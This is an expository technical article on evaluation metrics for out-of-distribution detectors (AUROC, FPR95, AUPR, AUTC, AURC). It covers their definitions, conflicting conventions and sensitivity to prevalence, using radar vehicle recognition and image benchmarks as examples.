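# Evaluation metrics and benchmark transfer for out-of-distribution detection

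## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and how is it tested?

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that runs alongside a classifier and flags inputs unlike the classifier's training data. A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, even an input that belongs to none of them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give two cases where this matters: a diagnostic system that encounters a disease missing from its training data, and a self-driving car that encounters a scene where it should hand control to a person. Researchers have published dozens of detectors since 2016 and compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of data with agreed scoring rules.

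### Why every input gets a label

Consider a radar target recogniser. MSTAR, a widely used collection of radar images of military vehicles, covers ten types, which Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, list as the 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60, BTR70, D7, T62, T72, ZIL131 and ZSU23. Most are armoured vehicles; the D7 is a bulldozer and the ZIL131 a truck. A neural network trained on these images first reduces each one to a list of numbers, the activations of its second-to-last layer, also known as the feature vector. From the feature vector it computes ten more numbers, one per vehicle type. These are the logits, z₁ to z₁₀. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

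pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The classifier outputs the vehicle with the highest probability. The ten probabilities always sum to one, with no option for "none of these", so it labels a bus, an eleventh kind of tank or a patch of static as one of the ten. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes this as a general feature of traditional classification. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the closed-world assumption, which is the designer's assumption that every future input will come from the same distribution as the training data.

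The winning probability is often high even for a strange input. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. This happens partly because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. For example, one logit of 5 against nine logits of 0 gives a probability of 94%.

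Adding an eleventh class for "anything else" would require training examples of anything else, and the supply of possible outliers is endless, as Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) point out in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Some methods train on a sample of outliers. Yang and colleagues find that these methods generally detect outliers much better, though the benefit depends heavily on how the sample relates to the outliers that turn up later.

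### In and out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source and the same classes as the classifier's training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, also called outliers, come from any other source or class. A semantic shift changes what the input shows, such as by introducing a new class. A covariate shift changes how the input looks but not its class, such as through a new sensor or background. Formally, if P(X, Y) is the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, a covariate shift changes only P(X), while a semantic shift changes both P(Y) and P(X).

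Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained radar classifiers on simulated images of the ten MSTAR vehicles with heavy noise added, then presented other data. Measured images of the same ten vehicles are a covariate shift. So are measured images of two of the vehicles taken from about 30° above the horizon instead of 14° to 17°, because the steeper angle shortens the shadows. Photographs of small objects and frames of pure noise combine covariate and semantic shift, since both their content and their appearance differ from the training data. An eleventh vehicle imaged by the same radar at the same angle would be a purely semantic shift.

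Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Yang and colleagues say most of the field thinks it should not, because a good classifier ought to recognise a T72 tank from a new angle, and flagging the image discards a correct answer. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious system may be right to refuse anything unfamiliar. Rainey and colleagues reply that researchers are still working on classifiers that cope with new conditions, which suggests that such classifiers do not exist yet. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift separately and describes a use for detecting each, such as identifying a bicycle as an unknown category or warning that performance may suffer because it is night.

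Some inputs are hard to class as either in-distribution or out-of-distribution. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a car with a large bullbar or a trailer, which is a familiar object with unfamiliar parts. Benchmark designers have to decide which of these cases count as outliers before anyone can score a detector on them.

### Scores and thresholds

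A detector gives each input a single number, the detector score. In this report, a higher score means the input is more like the training data. The detector flags an input as an outlier if its score falls below a threshold. Setting the threshold requires only ID data. For example, an engineer can score 1,000 vehicle images held out from training and set the threshold so that 50 of them score below it. The detector then accepts 95% of ID inputs, as long as new ones resemble those 1,000.

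Rainey and colleagues chose a stricter setting, meant to flag only 1% of ID images. In the four trained networks they examined closely, the detector flagged every photograph and every noise frame, 82% to 96% of the high-angle radar images, and 16% to 32% of the ordinary measured radar images. It also flagged about half or more of the simulated images without added noise, although the classifiers still identified the vehicles in them accurately.

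The detectors that matter most for benchmarks are post-hoc, meaning they compute the score from a trained classifier without retraining it. One family uses the classifier's outputs. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest class probability, and MaxLogit is the largest logit before softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed MaxLogit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* because a classifier with many similar classes may split its probability among several of them, which makes an ordinary image look out-of-distribution. The same problem could plausibly arise in radar images of the BTR60 and BTR70, two closely related troop carriers.

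The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced, is in its simplest form log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)). The three scores are tied together by an identity:

log MSP = MaxLogit − energy score

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other discards useful information. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an ID photograph and an OOD picture of a house number. The two images had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

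A second family of detectors measures distance between feature vectors. The Mahalanobis detector, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), finds the class whose average feature vector is closest to the input's and gives the input a higher score the closer it is. The distance gives less weight to directions in which the training data vary widely. The nearest-neighbour detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales all feature vectors to the same length and uses the negative distance to the k-th closest training example as the score, so it doesn't need class averages.

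The third family, activation shaping, edits the feature vector before computing a score, usually the energy score. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) observed in *ReAct* that outliers tend to produce a few very large activations, which inflate the logits, so ReAct caps unusually high activations. ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), removes a large share of the activations and lightly adjusts the rest. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) analyzed ASH in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* and concluded that removing activations harms detection, while scaling the remaining ones helps. Their method, SCALE, therefore keeps all of an input's activations and multiplies them by one factor, which tends to be larger for ID inputs.

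### The standard test

The usual way of testing such scores goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel. In one experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and used its 10,000 held-out test images as the ID inputs. For outliers, they used photographs from SUN, a collection covering 397 kinds of scene, resized to match the CIFAR-10 images. They computed the MSP of every image and measured how well it separated the ID inputs from the outliers. Their main summary was AUROC, the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counting as one half. MSP reached an AUROC of 95%, on a scale where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

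A score can be useless as a measure of confidence and still work as a detector, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The digit classifier gave the noise images 91% confidence, but MSP still had an AUROC of 90% on them because real digits usually scored even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel also ran the test on text and speech, and detection was harder when the outliers were more similar to the training data. With a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, AUROC was 80% when the outliers were tweets and 61% when they were blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

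Liang and colleagues used the same test for their detector, ODIN, which changes the MSP score in two ways. It divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax, and it shifts every pixel of the input very slightly in the direction that raises the highest softmax probability. The shift tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of outliers. They reported FPR95, the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped TinyImageNet images as outliers, FPR95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN.

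MSP and ODIN are no longer competitive. In 2021, Sun and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 31% for ReAct on a larger photographic test, compared with 56% for ODIN and 67% for MSP. The layout of the test was still in use in 2022, when *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) described it as common practice to take one whole dataset as ID and several others, which share no classes with it, as outliers.

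Radar researchers often build the test differently, by withholding some vehicle types from the classifier. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) randomly selects seven of the ten MSTAR types for the classifier and uses the other three as outliers. This design comes from open-set recognition, a related field with nearly the same goal. Because the known and unknown vehicles share a sensor and a setting, a detector cannot succeed merely by detecting a change in either.

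### Five choices behind every result

A figure like ODIN's 4.3% depends on the ID data, the outlier data, the classifier, the tuning and the metric, as well as the detector. Liang and colleagues published enough results to show what happens when each of these changes.

Training the same DenseNet on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, raises the 4.3% to 17.3%. The choice of outlier data can matter more. In another experiment, the network was trained on 80 of those hundred classes. ODIN then accepted 23% of the cropped TinyImageNet images but 81% of images from the 20 classes left out, only slightly better than the 84% that plain MSP accepted. In a similar result with radar images, Lee and Kim trained a network on the first five MSTAR vehicle types and found that MSP separated them well from the other five. When they swapped the two halves, MSP separated them much less clearly,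 even though the ten vehicles and the sensor were the same.

Changing the classifier from DenseNet to Wide ResNet raises the original 4.3% to 23.4%, even though the Wide ResNet made fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10 itself. Results can also differ between copies of the same design. Rainey and colleagues compared radar networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, and the share of noise-free simulated images flagged as outliers ranged from 48% to 92% across copies.

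Tuning means choosing a detector's adjustable settings. With a temperature of 1 and no pixel shift, ODIN is the same as MSP, so the whole fall from 34.7% to 4.3% comes from changing those two settings. Liang and colleagues chose them using 1,000 images from the outlier dataset they then tested on. A poor setting can also make a detector worse. In tests by Sun and colleagues, capping activations at the 90th percentile of their ID values lowered average FPR95 from 58% to 31%, but capping them at the 65th percentile raised it to 75%.

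How large an improvement looks, and sometimes whether there is one, depends on the metric. ODIN's gain in the original experiment looks much smaller as a rise in AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1% than as an eightfold cut in accepted outliers. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of textures, replacing MSP with the energy score improved FPR95 from 59% to 53% but worsened AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%.

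## What do AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR measure?

All the standard metrics start from the same material: one list of detector scores for ID test inputs and another for outliers. The two lists usually overlap, and each metric turns the overlap into a single number in its own way. Like AUROC, the others depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes nothing. (Some newer measures, such as AUTC, do use the score values, and belong with the problem of choosing a threshold.)

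### The ROC curve and AUROC

Take ID as the positive class. At a threshold t, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of outliers that it accepts:

TPR(t) = P(S_in ≥ t)

FPR(t) = P(S_out ≥ t)

Here S_in is the score of a random ID input and S_out the score of a random outlier. As the threshold falls, TPR and FPR both rise from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at each threshold.

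Suppose a detector gives three radar images of known vehicles the scores 9, 7 and 4, and two images of unknown vehicles the scores 6 and 2. With the threshold at 7, it accepts two of the three known vehicles and neither unknown one, so the ROC curve passes through the point where FPR is 0 and TPR is 2/3. Lowering the threshold adds one unknown vehicle at 6, the last known vehicle at 4, and the other unknown vehicle at 2.

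AUROC is the area under this curve. Each outlier contributes a strip of width 1/2, whose height is the share of known vehicles scoring above that outlier. The share is 2/3 for the outlier at 6 and 1 for the outlier at 2, so the area is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/6. Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are six ways to pair a known vehicle with an outlier, and the known vehicle scores higher in five of them. In symbols, with ties counting one half:

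AUROC = P(S_in > S_out) + ½ P(S_in = S_out)

AUROC stays the same if outliers become the positive class. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes also means reversing the sign of every score, and the two changes cancel.

### FPR95 and detection error

FPR95 describes one point on the ROC curve, the point at a height of 0.95. If t₉₅ is the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, then

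FPR95 = P(S_out ≥ t₉₅)

FPR95 describes a detector's behaviour at one threshold and leaves out the rest of the ROC curve. Papers sometimes list it among threshold-independent metrics, as *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) does, but it is threshold-independent only in the sense that nobody has to pick the threshold by hand.

A detector that guesses at random has an FPR95 of 95%, because when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs it also accepts 95% of outliers. A detector with an FPR95 near 90% is therefore close to useless, even if its AUROC is a little better than chance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a detector called GPN had an AUROC of 61% but accepted 92% of the outliers in a test on synthetic networks of linked data points. The outliers were points from unseen classes.

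Detection error combines the two kinds of mistake, rejected ID inputs and accepted outliers, and gives each a weight of one half. Researchers define it in two ways. Liang and colleagues compute it at the FPR95 threshold, where exactly 5% of ID inputs are rejected:

detection error = ½ (1 − 0.95) + ½ FPR95 = 2.5% + ½ FPR95

By this definition it adds nothing to FPR95. ODIN's FPR95 of 4.3% becomes a detection error of 4.7%, and any two detectors keep their order. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, instead take the lowest value over all thresholds:

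detection error = min over t of ½ P(S_in ≤ t) + ½ P(S_out > t)

They cite Liang and colleagues' paper among the sources of their metrics, but their formula is different. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) also uses the minimum. Finding the minimum requires the test outliers' scores, so it shows what the detector could achieve if someone chose the threshold using those scores.

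### Three detectors with the same AUROC

A small model makes the differences between these metrics easy to calculate. Let ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation 1, and let outlier scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The difference between a random ID score and a random outlier score is then also normal, with mean d and variance 1 + s², so

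AUROC = Φ(d / √(1 + s²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is d − 1.645, and so

FPR95 = 1 − Φ((d − 1.645) / s)

Three detectors differ in the spread of their outlier scores, which is narrower than that of the ID scores for the first (s = 0.5), the same for the second (s = 1) and wider for the third (s = 3). We can choose d for each detector so that all three have an AUROC of 92.1%.

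| | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ID score, d | 1.58 | 2.00 | 4.47 |
| AUROC | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Outliers accepted at 95% ID acceptance (FPR95) | 55% | 36% | 17% |
| ID inputs flagged at 95% outlier detection | 22% | 36% | 68% |
| Detection error at 95% ID acceptance | 30% | 21% | 11% |
| Lowest detection error at any threshold | 13% | 16% | 11% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel rate an AUROC above 90% as excellent, on a rough scale that they call debatable. All three detectors exceed 90%, but the one with s = 0.5 accepts more than half of the outliers at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ID inputs. That threshold is −0.06, just below the average outlier score. With s = 3, the threshold is 2.83 and flags 83% of the outliers, many of which are easy to catch because they score far below every ID input.

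The order reverses if the detector has to catch 95% of outliers instead. The threshold then moves to 1.645 × s, and the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged is Φ(1.645s − d). With s = 3, about 7% of outliers score higher than the average ID input, so the threshold must be above that average to catch 95% of them, and more than half of the ID inputs are flagged. With s = 0.5, the outliers are close together, and a threshold of 0.82 catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 22% of ID inputs. A single threshold is not the best possible rule for such scores, but every metric here assumes one.

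The last two rows show that the definition of detection error can also change a ranking. The narrow detector looks clearly worse than the middle one at 95% ID acceptance, but slightly better when each detector is evaluated at its own best threshold.

Real detectors also behave like this. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested several detectors on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six outlier datasets. The energy score and MCD, which trains two classifiers to disagree about extra images, had almost identical AUROCs of 83.8% and 83.9%, but the energy score had a much better FPR95, at 50% compared with 73%. MCD was better at very strict thresholds. When only 1% of outliers were let in, it accepted and correctly classified 28% of ID images, compared with 9% for the energy score. The two ROC curves evidently cross, which can't be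 seen from the AUROCs alone.

### Which class is positive?

The name "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which class is positive. If ID is positive, the metric is FPR95 as defined above. If OOD is positive, it is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The third and fourth rows of the table show these two metrics, which agree for s = 1 only because the two distributions are mirror images.

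Both conventions are in current use. Liang and colleagues treat ID as positive, as do *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* and the 2023 graph paper on energy scores. Two more recent graph papers, *What Information Matters?* (2026) and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026), define FPR95 as the rate at which ID samples are mistaken for outliers, so their figures are not comparable with the 2023 paper's. Their choice is defensible because in most fields the positive class is what a test is looking for. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give this reason for treating outliers as positive in *OpenOOD v1.5*. The original OpenOOD benchmark, by Yang and colleagues, treated ID as positive, so the definition changed between the two versions.

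The quantity reported as FPR95 can depend on the software, and a researcher may not notice the difference. The Python library pytorch-ood labels outliers as positive when it computes FPR95, although its documentation refers readers to Liang and colleagues' paper, which labels ID data as positive. Another library, detectors, also labels ID data as positive. For the same scores from the narrow detector in the table, pytorch-ood would return 22% and detectors would return 55%.

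A definition can also mix the conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, treats outliers as positive but describes FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of ID data are correctly classified. Read literally, that rate is always 5%, because the false positives would be the 5% of ID inputs misclassified as outliers. The intended figure is presumably the share of outliers accepted as ID.

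For example, suppose one paper reports an FPR95 of 22% for the narrow detector with OOD as the positive class, and another reports 36% for the middle detector with ID as the positive class. A reader comparing these figures would prefer the narrow detector, even though its FPR95 would be 55% under the second paper's convention. AUROC does not reveal the difference, since it is 92.1% for both detectors under either convention.

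The ID-positive version has the practical advantage that its threshold can be set using only ID data, whereas setting a threshold that catches 95% of outliers requires a sample of those outliers. From here on, FPR95 refers to the ID-positive version.

### Precision, AUPR and rare outliers

None of the rates so far depends on how common outliers are, which matters a great deal to an operator who has to respond to alarms. Suppose the detector with s = 1 accepts 95% of ID images and runs on 10,000 radar images, of which 100 show unknown vehicles. It wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 images of known vehicles, giving 495 false alarms. It also flags about 64% of the images of unknown vehicles, so only about 64 of its 559 alarms, or 11%, are correct.

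If half of the 10,000 images showed unknown vehicles, the same detector at the same threshold would raise 250 false alarms and make about 3,190 detections, so 93% of its alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms is the precision, and the share of outliers caught is the recall. Writing π for the share of outliers in the data (the prevalence), r for the recall and f for the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged:

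precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Lowering π while holding r and f constant always lowers the precision, as long as some ID inputs are wrongly flagged.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, and AUPR is the area under it. This metric, unlike AUROC, changes with the choice of positive class, so it comes in two versions. AUPR-Out treats outliers as positive, as in the radar calculation. AUPR-In treats ID inputs as positive, which makes precision the share of accepted inputs that really are ID. Cai and colleagues compute the area as average precision:

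AUPR = Σⱼ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) Pⱼ

Pⱼ and Rⱼ are the precision and recall after classifying as positive every input down to the j-th distinct score, starting with the scores most typical of the positive class. In the example with five radar images, the outliers scored 2 and 6, and a known vehicle scored 4. Precision is 1 when the first outlier is included and 2/3 when the second is included, so AUPR-Out is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3 = 5/6. Both software libraries instead join the points of the curve with straight lines, which can give a slightly different area.

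Papers differ in which version they call simply "AUPR". In the original OpenOOD it is AUPR-In, while Cai and colleagues mean AUPR-Out. The choice can change which detector scores higher. In Yang and colleagues' test of the energy score and MCD, MCD had the higher AUPR-In (83.4% to 77.2%), but the energy score had the higher AUPR-Out (85.1% to 80.5%). AUPR-In is sensitive to outliers among the very highest scores, where MCD did better, and AUPR-Out is sensitive to ID inputs among the lowest scores.

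Prevalence strongly affects both versions. For the detector with s = 1, AUPR-In and AUPR-Out are both about 92% when half of the test inputs are outliers. When 1% are outliers, AUPR-Out falls to about 27% and AUPR-In rises to about 99.9%. A detector that guesses has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives, which here is 1% for AUPR-Out and 99% for AUPR-In.

Hendrycks and Gimpel print the guessing value beside every AUPR for this reason. In their tests of MSP on scene photographs and on tweets, AUPR-In was 89% for the photographs and 98% for the tweets, although AUROC was higher for the photographs. AUPR-In was higher for the tweets because ID inputs made up 92% of the text test set, compared with about a third of the photographic one.

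The proportion of outliers in a benchmark usually reflects how many images its creators could collect. Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 ID images in the largest photographic test of *OpenOOD v1.5*. One of the outlier datasets, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images, and another, NINCO, has 5,879. Outliers therefore make up 52% of one test set and 12% of the other, but these proportions don't reflect how often a deployed classifier would meet them. A difference between a detector's AUPR-Out on SSB-hard and on NINCO would mostly reflect dataset size, unless the detector's ability differed greatly between them.

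Researchers disagree about whether AUPR's dependence on prevalence is a strength. *What Information Matters?* argues that AUROC can look too optimistic when outliers are rare and that AUPR suits such data better. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects this argument, noting that AUPR is often lower than AUROC on unbalanced data because the two measure different things. It adds that AUPR has no clear interpretation. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) observes that raising AUROC to a power could also make it look less optimistic, without making it a better metric. The important questions are whether the two metrics rank detectors differently and which ranking suits the application.

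The objections seem right for benchmarks whose mix of inliers and outliers merely reflects how the data were collected. An operator who expects one unknown vehicle per hundred needs to know the precision, but can calculate it from r, f and π at the threshold in use. An AUPR from a test set that is half outliers does not give that precision. If a paper reports AUPR, it helps to give a separate value for each prevalence, as Cai and colleagues do for 10% and 50%.

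AUROC, FPR95 under either convention and both equal-weight versions of detection error do not change systematically with prevalence, but precision and both forms of AUPR do. The detection error in the detectors library also changes with prevalence, because it weights the two kinds of mistake by their classes' shares of the test set before taking the minimum over thresholds. Accepting every input gives an error equal to the share of outliers, so on a test set like the one with NINCO, this version cannot exceed 12% even for a poor detector.

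AUROC and FPR95 are independent of prevalence only while the mix of outliers stays the same. DeVries and Taylor, for example, pool five outlier datasets and apply a single threshold, because a deployed detector would have to do the same. The AUROC and FPR95 on a pool are the averages of the values for the separate datasets, weighted by dataset size. Adding many easy outliers to a pool therefore improves both figures without any change to the detector.

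### Small outlier sets

A metric computed from a finite test set is an estimate, and a small outlier set makes it a noisy one. FPR95 is a simple proportion once the threshold is fixed. With m independent outliers, its standard error is

√(FPR95 × (1 − FPR95) / m)

For the detector with s = 1 and 100 outliers, this standard error is 4.8 percentage points. The true FPR95 is 36%, but about 95% of such test sets would give a value between 27% and 46%. With 10,000 outliers, the range shrinks to between 35% and 37%. AUROC varies less because it uses each outlier's position in the whole ranking, not only which side of the threshold it falls on. With 100 outliers, its standard error is about 1.3 points, and the corresponding range is roughly 89.5% to 94.5%.

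Those calculations assume an ID test set large enough to fix the threshold exactly. If the threshold is set from 1,000 ID images, sampling error in the threshold can shift FPR95 by up to about 5 points in either direction, however many outliers there are, which is another reason to distrust small differences in FPR95.

Rarity can therefore add noise to AUROC without changing its expected value. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compared metrics for six classification models while varying the prevalence. AUROC stayed nearly constant apart from small fluctuations when prevalence was extremely low, while precision changed much more.

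Confidence intervals indicate the size of this sampling noise. The medical guidance paper reports an AUROC of 0.91 for one diagnostic model, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 0.93. In outlier detection, researchers often report an average over several training runs instead. DeVries and Taylor, for example, average over five. This accounts for variation between trained networks, but every run uses the same outliers, so it does not show how the result would change with a different sample of outliers. Two detectors tested on the same images share much of the sampling noise, so an interval for the difference between their scores is usually narrower than their separate intervals suggest.

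The number of images can also overstate the amount of evidence. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested detectors on 20 runs of a simulated spacecraft landing, with a fault introduced partway through each. Each run supplied up to 334 scores after the fault began, but scores from neighbouring moments resemble each other. The paper therefore estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap over whole runs, which repeatedly draws 20 runs at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the metric. A radar test has the same problem if its outliers are several hundred images of one bulldozer from different angles. These images can show fairly precisely how well a detector recognises that bulldozer as unknown, but they contain only one example of an unknown vehicle.

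## What do the standard metrics leave out when a threshold must be set?

An operator has to fix one threshold before any outlier arrives. AUROC is little help because it summarises performance across all thresholds. FPR95 describes a single threshold, but not necessarily one that suits the application. Both metrics also measure how well the detector tells one dataset from another, but an operator may care more about whether the classifier's answer is right.

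### How quickly errors rise

Suppose two detectors give scores between 0 and 1. The first spreads its ID scores evenly between 0.8 and 1 and its outlier scores between 0 and 0.2. The second spreads its ID scores evenly between 0.5 and 0.6 and its outlier scores between 0.4 and 0.5. Both have an AUROC of 100%, and a threshold of 0.5 works perfectly for both. If the threshold moves to 0.55, the first detector still makes no mistakes, but the second flags half of all ID inputs.

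Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated nine detectors to show this effect, including some with a perfect AUROC. They proposed a metric that registers it, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). To compute it, one plots the share of ID inputs flagged and the share of outliers accepted against the threshold, from 0 to 1, and averages the areas under the two curves:

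AUTC = ½ ∫ P(S_in < t) dt + ½ ∫ P(S_out ≥ t) dt

Lower is better. For scores between 0 and 1, the first integral equals one minus the mean ID score and the second equals the mean outlier score, so the formula reduces to

AUTC = ½ (1 − (mean ID score − mean outlier score))

The first detector above has an AUTC of 0.10 and the second 0.45. A detector whose two means are equal gets 0.5.

AUTC has several weaknesses, most of which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. It needs scores between 0 and 1, so an energy score, which has no upper limit, must be rescaled first, and the choice of rescaling affects the AUTC. It gives both kinds of error equal weight. Transforming the scores can also change it, even if their order stays the same. Stretching the second detector's scores apart would make them match the first's and cut its AUTC from 0.45 to 0.10, but a threshold that accepts 95% of ID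 inputs would flag the same images before and after. AUTC is therefore informative only if the size of the differences between scores matters, for instance because an engineer sets the threshold by hand.

### One threshold for all outliers

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested two real detectors, ODIN and SNGP, both trained on CIFAR-10. SNGP is a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer. They took outliers from TinyImageNet, LSUN (photographs of scenes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and applied the same threshold to all three datasets. They chose this threshold either to accept 95% of ID images or to balance the two error rates on a separate outlier dataset, CIFAR-100.

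| Detector and threshold | ID images flagged | TinyImageNet missed | LSUN missed | SVHN missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, 95% of ID accepted | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN, set on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, 95% of ID accepted | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP, set on CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

At the 95% threshold, ODIN missed about one in 23 TinyImageNet images but half of the house-number images. The threshold was the same in all three tests because it depends only on ID scores, but nobody knows the miss rate in advance.

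A threshold chosen to catch 95% of outliers, or optimised on each test set, changes with the outlier dataset. At one threshold, ODIN misses 18.5% of SVHN images and wrongly flags 18.5% of in-distribution images, but finding that threshold requires labelled SVHN images. A benchmark that tunes the threshold separately for each outlier dataset reports results that no detector deployed with a single threshold could achieve across all of them.

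In practice, one can set the threshold on a separate outlier dataset, but the result depends heavily on which dataset is used. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 and is hard to separate from it, so using it led to a strict threshold and nearly four times as many false alarms. On TinyImageNet, ODIN's two error rates are equal at 4.7%, so validating on that dataset would have put the threshold close to the 95% one, and ODIN would again have missed about half of the house numbers.

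The same experiment gives a reason to be careful with AUTC. On TinyImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN, 26% to 34%. But ODIN has the higher AUROC and misses less than a third as many images at the 95% threshold. SNGP's AUTC is better only because its ID scores lie closer to the end of the scale. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether greater separation makes a detector more robust in use.

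### Outliers or errors?

AUTC, like AUROC, measures only how well a detector separates ID from OOD inputs. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) notes that AUTC does not account for whether the classifier labels the ID inputs correctly. In failure detection, by contrast, a detector should flag every input the classifier gets wrong, whether it is ID or OOD.

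Both goals require flagging new classes, since a classifier trained on ten types of vehicle is always wrong about an eleventh. The goals differ on a T72 that the classifier mistakes for a T62 in an ordinary test image, which is an error but not an outlier. They also differ on a T72 that it recognises correctly from an unusual angle.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that many papers on outlier detection set out to catch a classifier's mistakes but then test something else. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, add that the outlier label is often arbitrary under covariate shift. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images by a factor of two, a classifier still labelled 80% of them correctly, and at a factor of four it labelled 38% correctly. There is no obvious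 brightness at which the images become outliers. A detector that flagged every image at a factor of two would discard four correct answers for each mistake it caught.

A classifier's errors on known classes can easily outnumber the outliers. In the stream of 10,000 radar images with 100 unknown vehicles, a classifier that correctly labels 95% of the known vehicles would make 495 mistakes on known vehicles and 100 on unknown ones. A perfect outlier detector would catch only the 100 mistakes on unknown vehicles, or 17% of the errors.

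Guérin and colleagues measured this gap on benchmark data, where outliers are much more common. They simulated a perfect outlier detector on 27 outlier datasets with two networks each. In the tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It did worse under covariate shift and on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the classifier. In those tests it also rejected many correct predictions.

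### Risk and coverage

Researchers usually measure failure detection with the risk-coverage curve. The detector accepts inputs in order of score, starting with the highest. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted so far, and selective risk is the share of those that the classifier gets wrong. AURC, the area under this curve, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

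For example, a radar classifier might process five images, one of which shows a bus:

| Image, from highest score to lowest | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T72 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | wrong | 40% | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| D7 | right | 60% | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| ZIL131 | right | 80% | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| BMP2, labelled BTR60 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 | 2/5 |

Averaging the selective risks gives an AURC of 0.30. The bus and the mislabelled BMP2 both count as errors, though only the bus is an outlier.

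The last column shows generalised risk, a variant from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). It divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including those rejected. Its average over all levels of coverage, called AUGRC, is 0.20 here.

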